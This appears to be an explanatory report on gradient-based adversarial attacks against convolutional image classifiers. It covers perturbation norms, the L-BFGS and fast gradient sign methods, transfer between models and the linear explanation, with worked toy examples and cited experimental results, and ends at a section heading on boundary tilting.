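# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on convolutional networks for image classification, object detection and segmentation

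## How a small change to an image can fool a network, and what independent outputs are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation. In images, it can be so faint that a person can't see it even when comparing the two pictures side by side. Carlini and Wagner (2016) report an extreme case in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, where changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, one step of brightness out of 255, made a well-known image classifier return a wrong label.

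Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbation. An adversarial perturbation has a particular direction, which the attacker computes from the gradient of the network's loss. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for the perturbed images they found this way in their work on deep networks. Six methods published between 2013 and 2017 cover the main ways of doing this calculation.

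The convolutional networks in this report perform three tasks. Image classification gives one label to a whole image. Object detection draws boxes around objects and labels each box, and semantic segmentation labels every pixel.

### From pixels to a label

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of $h$ by $w$ pixels has $hw$ numbers, and a colour image has three times as many, because each pixel has one each for red, green and blue. Some papers keep the numbers as integers from 0 to 255 and others scale them to between 0 and 1, so a change of 8 in one paper is a change of 8/255, or about 0.03, in another.

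A convolutional network passes this list through a series of layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across the image. At each position, it multiplies each pixel value under the grid by its weight and adds up the results. The layer's output then goes through a simple non-linear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer takes the result as its input, so numbers deeper in the network depend on larger patches of the image. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) dates the rise of deep learning in computer vision to 2012, when a convolutional network did strikingly well on a large recognition task. Nearly every operation in such a network has a derivative, which an attacker can use.

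The last layer produces one score per class. These scores, $z_1, \dots, z_m$, are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax preserves the order.

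Training needs a number for how wrong an answer is. Classifiers normally use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$:

$$J(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$$

The loss is 0.41 if the correct class is the one with probability 0.67, and 2.41 if it is the one with probability 0.09.

Three collections of labelled images recur in the experiments. MNIST holds greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet is much larger. The version that most attack papers use has 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, and 50,000 photographs for validation alone. Two networks also recur. Inception-v3 is a convolutional network from Google whose layers apply filters of several sizes side by side. ResNet, short for residual network, adds the input of each block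 of layers to the block's output. This shortcut let its designers train networks more than a hundred layers deep.

### The gradient in the weights and the gradient in the pixels

During training, the backpropagation algorithm starts from the loss and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. For each weight, the gradient gives how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images.

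An attack instead holds the weights fixed and treats the pixels as the variables. Backpropagation can continue past the first layer to the image, where it gives the gradient $\nabla_x J(x, y)$, with one number for each pixel value. The attacker steps up this gradient to increase the loss on the correct class.

A classifier small enough to work by hand makes the step visible. Suppose that an image has only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and that the whole network is one weighted sum:

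$$g(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$$

The classifier outputs class A if $g$ is positive and class B otherwise. The image $x = (0.8, 0.2)$ has $g = 2.4 - 0.8 = 1.6$, so the classifier outputs A, which is the correct label. With $g$ and 0 as the logits of A and B, softmax gives A a probability of 0.83, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.18.

By the chain rule, both gradients have the slope of the loss with respect to $g$ as a factor, which is about −0.168 at this image. Multiplying this slope by the pixels gives the gradient with respect to the weights, (−0.13, −0.03), so training would raise both weights slightly. Multiplying it by the weights gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, (−0.50, 0.67), so the attacker lowers the first pixel and raises the second.

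The direction of a change matters far more than its size. If the attacker moves each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that the gradient shows will lower the score, the image becomes (0.7, 0.3) and the score drops from 1.6 to 0.9. If both pixels instead rise by the same amount, the score drops only to 1.5. Real networks take in many more pixels. Inception-v3, for example, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. Tiny changes to all of these numbers, each in the harmful direction, can add up to a large change in the logits. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its explanation of adversarial examples on this sum.

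The toy classifier is easier to attack than a real network in one respect, because its score has the same slope everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient describes the loss only near the current image, and after a long step it may point the wrong way. Several of the methods therefore take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each.

### The size of a perturbation

"Slightly altered" needs a measure. Write $r$ for the perturbation, so that the altered image is $x + r$. Attack papers mostly use one of three sizes for $r$:

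- The L0 norm is the number of pixels that change. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel as changed if any of its three values differs.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$. It can stay small when many pixels change by a little.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |r_i|$. It puts no limit on how many pixels change.

L0 is commonly called a norm, although it is not one in the strict mathematical sense, as *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) notes. Doubling a perturbation should double its norm, but L0 counts the changed pixels, and that count stays the same.

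The choice of norm decides which perturbation counts as small. Here are three hand-picked perturbations of the toy image (0.8, 0.2), each of which turns the answer from A to B:

| Perturbation | New score $g$ | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, +0.45) | −0.20 | 1 | 0.450 | 0.45 |
| (−0.20, +0.28) | −0.12 | 2 | 0.344 | 0.28 |
| (−0.25, +0.25) | −0.15 | 2 | 0.354 | 0.25 |

Each row does best under a different norm, so figures in different norms cannot be compared. L2 figures also cannot be compared across datasets. A change of 1/255 to every value has an L2 norm of 0.11 on an MNIST digit and 2.0 on an image of Inception-v3's input size, although its L-infinity norm is 1/255 in both cases.

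These distance metrics may match human eyesight poorly. Carlini and Wagner write that no distance metric is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity, and they decline to say which is best. In practice, researchers limit the change to a size that looks harmless. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to an L-infinity change of at most 16 out of 255, reasoning that people would see such a change as slight noise, if they saw it at all. Papers write this limit, the attack's budget, as epsilon ($\epsilon$).

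### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it must produce one label that the attacker chose beforehand. An attacker who can run a targeted attack against every wrong class can also produce an untargeted one by keeping the result closest to the original image. On ImageNet, an untargeted success can be as minor as changing the label from one breed of sled dog to another, so Kurakin and colleagues also targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability for the image.

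Results for targeted attacks also depend on the choice of target. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. On ImageNet, they estimated the easiest and hardest from a sample of 100 classes to save time.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and usually relies on transfer, which means computing an adversarial example on another model, the surrogate, and using it against the target model. Quite often the example works on the target too. Carlini and Wagner gave this as a reason to assume white-box access throughout, since an attacker without it can train a substitute.

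Adversarial training is a defence that trains a model on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attack but adversarial examples still exist, so the model looks robust to anyone who relies on that gradient.

### Two problem statements and six methods

The attacker wants to make the network give a wrong answer and keep the perturbation small. These goals conflict, and there are two standard ways to balance them.

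A minimum-distortion attack insists on the wrong answer and makes the perturbation as small as it can. With $C(x)$ for the label that the classifier outputs, the untargeted version, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, state it for the L2 norm, is

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x + r) \neq C(x)$$

Szegedy and colleagues had posed the targeted version two years earlier, which requires that $C(x+r) = t$ for a chosen label $t$ and that every pixel stay between 0 and 1.

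A fixed-budget attack insists on the limit and does as much damage as it can inside it. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, write this as

$$\max_{r} J(x + r, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Gradient descent cannot handle the minimum-distortion problem directly, because a label either changes or does not, so the condition on $C$ has no useful derivative (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024, *AttackBench*). Each minimum-distortion method therefore needs a way around this. A fixed-budget attack does not, but it may use its whole budget when a quarter would have been enough, and it may also fail.

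The two kinds of attack also produce different results. A minimum-distortion attack gives a distance for each image, which papers summarise by a mean or median. A fixed-budget attack gives a success rate or robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack at the stated budget. Robust accuracy can be calculated from the distances. Suppose that a minimum-distortion attack finds distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for four test images that the model classified correctly. At a budget of 0.25, the model still classifies two of the four correctly, so robust accuracy is 50%. Fixed-budget attacks can also be used to find minimum distances. Cinà and colleagues ran them repeatedly, doubling the budget after a failure and halving it after a success, and then narrowed the range to find the smallest budget that worked.

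Every such figure is only an upper bound on the model's robustness. If an attack finds a perturbation of length 0.3, a better attack might still find one of length 0.2. Testing at a single budget can also mislead, because one model may be more robust than another at small budgets and less robust at large ones. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested budgets other than the customary one, and 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved five or more places in the L2 ranking.

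The six methods divide evenly between the two problems:

| Method | Year | Norm | Problem | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 2013 | L2 | smallest perturbation | many |
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | 2014 | L-infinity | greatest loss within a budget | one |
| DeepFool | 2015 | L2, extends to others | smallest perturbation | several |
| Iterative FGSM | 2016 | L-infinity | greatest loss within a budget | several to many |
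| Carlini and Wagner | 2016 | L0, L2 and L-infinity | smallest perturbation | many |
| Momentum iterative FGSM | 2017 | L-infinity, extends to L2 | greatest loss within a budget | several to many |

Iterative FGSM is also called the basic iterative method, BIM or I-FGSM. Both the fixed-budget and minimum-distortion problem statements are still in use. The standard public rankings of robust models use the fixed-budget form, and Scionis and colleagues argue for replacing it there with ensembles of minimum-distortion attacks.

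### Independent and structured outputs

One can also sort attacks by what the network produces, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) do when reviewing earlier work in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*. They list all six methods, along with attacks on detection and segmentation, under networks with independent outputs. Citing other people's results, they remark that popular classifiers such as ResNet and Inception-v3 are very vulnerable. Their own experiments all concern image captioning, and they do not test the six attacks on classifiers, detectors or segmentation networks.

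What classification, detection and segmentation share is the form of the loss. It is a sum of separate terms, one for each output:

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f_i(x), y_i)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the network's $i$-th output, $y_i$ the correct answer for it and $\ell$ a loss such as cross-entropy. A classifier has a single label, so $N = 1$. A detector has one or more terms for each candidate box, and a segmentation network has one for each pixel, or 250,000 for a 500 by 500 image. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and backpropagation starts from the single number $L$, so one backward pass gives the attacker the combined gradient of all 250,000 terms. An attack written for a classifier therefore needs little more than a new loss to work on a detector or a segmentation network. The attacker can also leave terms out, or give some of them a false target, without changing the rest.

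Outputs are "independent" here if none of them serves as an input to another. They can still be statistically dependent. Neighbouring pixels in a street scene usually have the same label, and the network computes their scores from overlapping patches of the image, so a perturbation that makes the network mislabel one pixel will often make it mislabel the next. Some segmentation models let their outputs interact, so those outputs are not independent even in this sense.

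Captioning is the standard contrast. The systems that Xu and colleagues attacked use a convolutional network to read the image and a recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time, to write the sentence. Each word depends on the words before it. The probability of a caption $S$ of $N$ words for an image $x$ is a product:

$$P(S \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(S_t \mid S_1, \dots, S_{t-1}, x)$$

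Captions are structured outputs. If the perturbation changes the second word, the probabilities for the third word change too. Choosing a word is a discrete step, so no gradient passes through it. *AICAttack* (2024) likewise states that the gradient is harder to compute for captioning than for classification because the words interact.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the logarithm of the product is again a sum, with one term per word. If the attacker has fixed the target sentence, every earlier word is known and can be fed to the model, so the gradient is about as easy to get as it is for segmentation. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) uses this technique, called teacher forcing, against models that answer questions about images, and describes the resulting loss as a core component of recent attacks on such models.

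The attack gets harder when the attacker leaves some words open, because the loss then has to cover every way of filling the gaps. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and three gaps, there are a trillion possible sentences. Xu and colleagues made the sum manageable by keeping only the three most likely words for each gap, which leaves 27 combinations, but the attack still succeeded less often. Against one captioning model, the success rate of one of their two methods fell from 99% with every word fixed to 56% with three words open, and the other fell from 98% to 75%.

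Untargeted attacks on captions raise a different problem, which is how to measure success. A classifier picks from a fixed list, so every wrong answer is still a valid label and researchers can count the errors. But countless strings of words close to a sensible caption are meaningless. When Xu and colleagues pushed a captioning model away from its original sentence without specifying a new one, it produced ungrammatical output. They concluded that a success rate for such attacks would make no sense.

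## 2013: L-BFGS and the discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues showed that a deep network can label a photograph correctly but mislabel an image that differs from it imperceptibly. People arguing for deep learning in the early 2010s had focused on harder cases, such as recognising an object from an angle that the training images did not include. They had assumed that imperceptible changes would not affect a correct label, since tiny changes to an image do not normally change what it shows. Szegedy and colleagues stated this assumption formally: for some small radius $\epsilon$ around a training image $x$, the network gives the correct class a high probability at every $x + r$ with $\|r\| < \epsilon$.

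The paper that reported adversarial examples also presented an unrelated finding about what the individual units of a network represent. In an interview published by Scale AI, Christian Szegedy, the paper's lead author and a researcher at Google, recalled having the adversarial examples "lying in my drawer". The machine-learning conference ICLR named the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award in 2024 and credited it with helping to start research on attacks and defences.

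### Evasion before deep networks

Gradient-based attacks on simpler classifiers already existed. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) studied attackers who want a malicious file or email to pass as harmless. Their fixed-budget attack uses gradient descent to lower the classifier's score while staying within a maximum distance of the original. They named L-BFGS as an alternative to gradient descent.

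Their main test was on malicious PDF files, which the classifiers judged by counting keywords. Keywords are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove without breaking the file. Even so, adding five to ten was nearly always enough to get past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker had only a surrogate classifier trained on 100 files labelled by the target. Small neural networks appeared much more robust, but only because their score was so flat in places that gradient descent stopped after a few steps, and researchers later learned to distrust this kind of robustness.

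Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten "3" so that a classifier labeled it a "7", but they did not try to hide the change from people, and their networks had a single hidden layer. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a deep network misclassify an image.

### The problem and its replacement

For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values and a target label $l$, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to solve

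$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

where $f$ is the label that the network outputs. The second condition, the box constraint, keeps every pixel value valid.

The label condition has no useful derivative, and the images that a deep network labels $l$ can also form a region of any shape. A search that moves by small steps may therefore settle on one part of the region's edge when another part is closer to the original image. Tabacof and Valle (2015) showed in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* that the untargeted version of the problem is non-convex even for a linear classifier.

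Szegedy and colleagues therefore moved the label condition into the quantity to be minimised:

$$\min_r \; c\,\|r\|_2 + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The loss has a gradient, unlike the label condition. Cross-entropy is the usual choice, although Carlini and Wagner later found it the worst of seven candidates. The constant $c > 0$ sets the weight of the perturbation's length relative to the loss. This penalty method can find the exact solution if the loss is convex, but a deep network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation.

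### What L-BFGS does

L-BFGS stands for limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno, after the four mathematicians who developed the full-memory version. In gradient descent, the gradient gives the downhill direction but not how far to move. Newton's method calculates the distance from the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. If the slope along one pixel goes from −4 to −2 after a move of 0.1, another move of 0.1 should bring it to zero, at the minimum.

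For a whole image, the curvature is a matrix with an entry for every pair of pixel values. Tabacof and Valle attacked an ImageNet network that takes in 146,523 numbers, so its matrix would have about 21 billion entries. A quasi-Newton method never computes this matrix. It estimates the curvature from how the gradient changed over earlier steps, and L-BFGS saves memory by keeping only the most recent ones (Tabacof and Valle kept 15). At step $k$, as *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) sets out, the algorithm moves in the direction

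$$d_k = -H_k g_k$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient and $H_k$ the current estimate of the inverse of the curvature matrix. It tries a step of length 1 first and changes the length if the function has not fallen enough.

The box constraint needs no extra term because the L-BFGS-B variant accepts a lower and upper limit for each variable. A pixel that reaches 0 or 1 can stay there while the others keep changing.

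### The search for c

The attacker does not know in advance which value of $c$ will work. The earlier two-pixel classifier, $g(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$, shows what the constant does. The image (0.8, 0.2) has a score of 1.6 and the label A. The attacker wants B, for which the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{g})$. The shortest route to B runs in the direction (−0.6, 0.8) and crosses the boundary at a length of 0.32. Solving the penalty problem for five values of $c$ gives:

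| $c$ | Length of $r$ | New score $g$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.60 | A |
| 3 | 0.239 | 0.41 | A |
| 2.4 | 0.336 | −0.08 | B |
| 1 | 0.597 | −1.39 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.759 | −2.20 | B |

At $c = 5$, any change to the image raises the size penalty more than it lowers the loss, so the image stays the same. The attack succeeds for every $c$ below 2.5, and the perturbation gets longer as $c$ decreases. The shortest successful perturbation therefore comes from the largest $c$ that works.

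Szegedy and colleagues describe the opposite, a search for the minimum $c$ at which the minimiser gets the target label. Taken literally, this would push $c$ towards zero and produce needlessly large perturbations. It is probably a slip in the write-up, because the distortions they report are small. The description would be correct if $c$ multiplied the loss instead of the norm.

Later papers dealt with the slip in different ways. Carlini and Wagner kept $c$ on the norm, which they squared, but described searching for the $c$ that gives the closest adversarial example. In their own attack they put $c$ on the loss, so the smallest successful value is the right one to look for. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, left $c$ on the norm and told readers to increase it until the attack succeeds, which is the wrong direction because a larger $c$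 penalizes the perturbation more heavily.

Tabacof and Valle give a working procedure for choosing the constant, which in their version multiplies the loss. They start from a tiny value and double it until the attack succeeds. They then bisect, repeatedly trying the midpoint between the highest value known to fail and the lowest known to succeed, until the two nearly meet. Each trial is an L-BFGS-B run of up to 150 iterations, so they save time by starting each run from the previous perturbation.

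### Ostriches and digits

The best-known result concerns AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Szegedy and colleagues picked correctly classified photographs at random and altered them until AlexNet labelled every one an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508. For MNIST they define distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value,

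$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2}$$

with pixels between 0 and 1. If the AlexNet figure uses the same measure, the typical change was about 1.7 brightness steps out of 255. They also fooled a car detector built on a network with about a billion weights that had learned from unlabelled YouTube images. For every network and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original.

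Most of their measurements come from six small MNIST models. Three were linear classifiers that differed in weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. Two were networks with two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The sixth was a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The researchers needed average distortions between 0.058 and 0.14 to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero.

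The more accurate models were not harder to fool. The 100-unit network misclassified 1.64% of unaltered test digits, and fooling it took a distortion of 0.058. The linear classifier with the lightest weight decay misclassified 7.4% and took a distortion of 0.062. The linear classifier with the heaviest weight decay was the hardest to fool, at 0.14, but it misclassified a fifth of the unaltered digits.

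None of the six models was convolutional. Szegedy and colleagues had no MNIST results for convolutional networks, but expected them to behave similarly, based on trials with AlexNet. Gu and Rigazio (2014) tested one a year later in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Their convolutional network misclassified 0.90% of unaltered test digits and 100% of the adversarial ones, at an average distortion of 0.095. The averages for their fully connected networks were 0.084 and 0.087, so convolution gave little protection. To save time, they used one value of $c$ for each model instead of searching for a value for each image, so a full search would probably have found smaller distortions.

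### The first evidence of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues then tested each model's adversarial examples on the other five models. The table shows the percentage of images that each model got wrong. The first row is for the unaltered training images, and the last two rows are for images with Gaussian noise added.

| Examples computed on | Linear, light decay | Linear, medium | Linear, heavy | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder | Distortion |
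|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (unaltered) | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Linear, light decay | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear, heavy | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| 100-unit network | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
| 200-unit network | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
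| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
| (noise) | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| (noise) | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Noise with a distortion of 0.1 caused no errors in either two-layer network, while adversarial examples of the same size, computed on the medium linear classifier, caused error rates of 35.9% and 27.3%. In a separate demonstration, the researchers added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, but a model still classified 51% of them correctly.

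But transfer was uneven. The heavy linear classifier misclassified 22.7% of the light one's examples, only slightly more than the 21.2% of unaltered images it got wrong. The examples that transferred best also had the largest perturbations, so the table does not separate the effect of the surrogate model from the effect of perturbation size.

All six models were trained on the same images, so the adversarial examples might have depended on quirks of that training set. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one on the second, and computed adversarial examples from the test images. Examples for one first-half network fooled the other first-half network 26.2% of the time, but fooled the second-half network only 5.9% of the time. Noise of about the same size caused an error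 rate of 2.4% in the second-half network, so the examples did transfer across training sets, but only weakly.

Transfer grew quickly with perturbation size. When the researchers scaled up the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of 0.1 still produced rates under 3%. (They call this a 40% increase in distortion, but it is about 67%.) An attacker relying on transfer therefore has reason to use a perturbation well above the smallest one that fools the surrogate.

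Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit. Tabacof and Valle tested how small these pockets are by adding noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, with 100 random draws at each noise level. Moving all of the images out of the adversarial regions required noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation, so the regions are fairly large. Tabacof and Valle suggest that this helps explain transfer, because two networks with slightly different boundaries can both be wrong over much of the same region. The regions around the original photographs were still far more stable.

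### How much each layer can amplify a change

As a partial explanation, Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a perturbation. A layer $\phi_k$ has a Lipschitz constant $L_k$ if

$$\|\phi_k(x + r) - \phi_k(x)\| \le L_k \|r\|$$

for every $x$ and $r$. For a layer of weights followed by a ReLU, $L_k$ is at most the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a bound for the whole network.

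The bounds for AlexNet's five convolutional layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and those for its three fully connected layers were 3.12, 4 and 4. A perturbation can therefore start growing in the first layer. The product of the eight bounds is about 790,000.

That product is weak evidence because it is only an upper bound. As Szegedy and colleagues stressed, a small bound would prove that no small perturbation can change the output much, but a large bound does not prove that any can. A perturbation reaches the bound only if it leaves each layer in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Virmaux and Scaman (2018) computed an upper bound of 36 million for AlexNet and lowered it to 5.45 million with a better method. They thought the first figure was probably well above the true constant. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional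 Neural Networks* (2018) reports a ratio of only 0.0073 between the change in AlexNet's output and the change in its input, measured on pairs from 500 ImageNet photographs. Those photographs were not chosen to fool the network, so the ratio is little evidence about the worst case. The layer bounds also do not explain why adversarial examples transfer.

### The cost of the method

L-BFGS found very small perturbations but was slow. In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed it on a laptop to compare it with their much faster DeepFool. It took from over 2 seconds to over 50 seconds per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. At 50 seconds each, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take nearly six days. The researchers gave no L-BFGS figures for ImageNet and wrote that the method does not scale to large datasets.

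The amount of computation required also limited an early form of adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it and mixed it into the training data of a 100-unit MNIST network. The test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. They measured accuracy on ordinary digits and did not report whether the network had become harder to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote a year later that such training had not been practical because each new example required a computationally intensive constrained optimisation.

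## 2014: The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation

L-BFGS needed many gradient computations for each image. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one. They based it on their view that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too much like linear functions. FGSM became a standard tool, but researchers still disagree about this explanation.

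### Deriving the step

FGSM raises the loss as far as it can without changing any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The loss of a deep network is too complicated to maximise exactly, so the attacker replaces it with a linear approximation around the original image:

$$J(x + r, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i r_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

The first term does not depend on $r$, so only the sum matters. The L-infinity budget limits each $r_i$ separately, which means that the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The product $g_i r_i$ is largest when $r_i$ has the full size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, and it then equals $\epsilon |g_i|$. Doing this for every pixel value gives

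$$r = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The fast gradient sign method ignores the size of each gradient entry, so a pixel that hardly affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it strongly. This doesn't weaken the attack under the L-infinity norm, because changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change. Under an L2 budget, all the pixels share one limit, so the best step is proportional to the gradient itself, $r = \epsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$.

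For the two-pixel classifier $g(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$, the loss gradient at (0.8, 0.2) was (−0.50, 0.67), with signs (−1, +1). FGSM therefore lowers the first pixel by $\epsilon$ and raises the second by $\epsilon$, which changes the score from 1.6 to $1.6 - 7\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the image becomes (0.6, 0.4) and the score falls to 0.2, so the label is still A. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the image becomes (0.55, 0.45) and the score falls to −0.15, so the label changes to B. The label changes when $\epsilon$ exceeds $1.6/7 \approx 0.229$.

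The 7 in this example is the sum of the absolute weights. For any linear score with $n$ weights of average absolute size $m$, FGSM changes the score by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

Suppose a linear classifier takes images of Inception-v3's input size, so each image has $n = 268{,}203$ values, and all its weights have magnitude 0.01. Changing every value by 1/255 in the harmful direction moves the score by 10.5. Random noise of the same size moves it by only about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel. The typical effect of noise grows with $\sqrt{n}$, while the effect of FGSM grows with $n$.

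The targeted form steps down the gradient of the loss for a chosen label $t$:

$$r = -\epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, t))$$

The targeted and untargeted steps are the same with two classes but differ with many, and on Inception-v3 one targeted step seldom reaches the chosen label. The 2014 paper's closest experiment to a targeted attack starts from random noise instead of a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues took one gradient step towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class and succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks.

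### What one step did to the networks of 2014

The paper's best-known picture shows a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an early relative of Inception-v3, labels a gibbon after an FGSM step of $\epsilon = 0.007$. That is about one brightness step in an 8-bit image. It is a single demonstration, and the paper gives no error rate for ImageNet. The measured results are for smaller images:

| Dataset | Budget | Model | Error rate | Average confidence |
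|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | Softmax classifier with no hidden layer | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | 0.25 | Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | Convolutional maxout network | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network is one whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. Only the last of the three models is convolutional.

These budgets are large. On MNIST, a change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white and is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits without difficulty. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not a tenth of the brightness range.

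### What the linear explanation accounts for

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that the networks were too non-linear and that adversarial examples were hidden in small pockets of the input space. Designers choose units such as the ReLU because nearly linear networks are easier to train, but small, well-aimed changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear function's output.

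The network's near-linearity explains why a single step works. If the loss curved sharply near each image, the gradient there would be a poor guide to where the loss rises. Goodfellow et al. also varied $\epsilon$ for one MNIST digit and plotted the logits, which were almost piecewise linear in $\epsilon$. The digit kept its wrong label over a wide range of $\epsilon$, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets of input space.

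The linear explanation also covers why adversarial examples transfer between models. A perturbation raises a model's loss if it points broadly the same way as that model's gradient. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should share many adversarial examples and agree on the wrong label. To test this, the researchers computed adversarial examples on a maxout network and gave them to two shallow models. When a softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern, the corresponding figure was 54.3%.

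The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. This fits the linear account, since an RBF unit's response falls with distance from its centre instead of growing. RBF networks are a weak defence, though, because shallow ones classify poorly and the researchers could not train deeper ones well.

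The same experiments also gave evidence against two other explanations for adversarial examples. One was that they come from the quirks of individual models, which averaging many models should remove, but an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the adversarial examples. The other was that classifiers never learn what real digits look like, but a model trained to represent the digits themselves had an error rate of 97.5%.

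### The objection from boundary tilting

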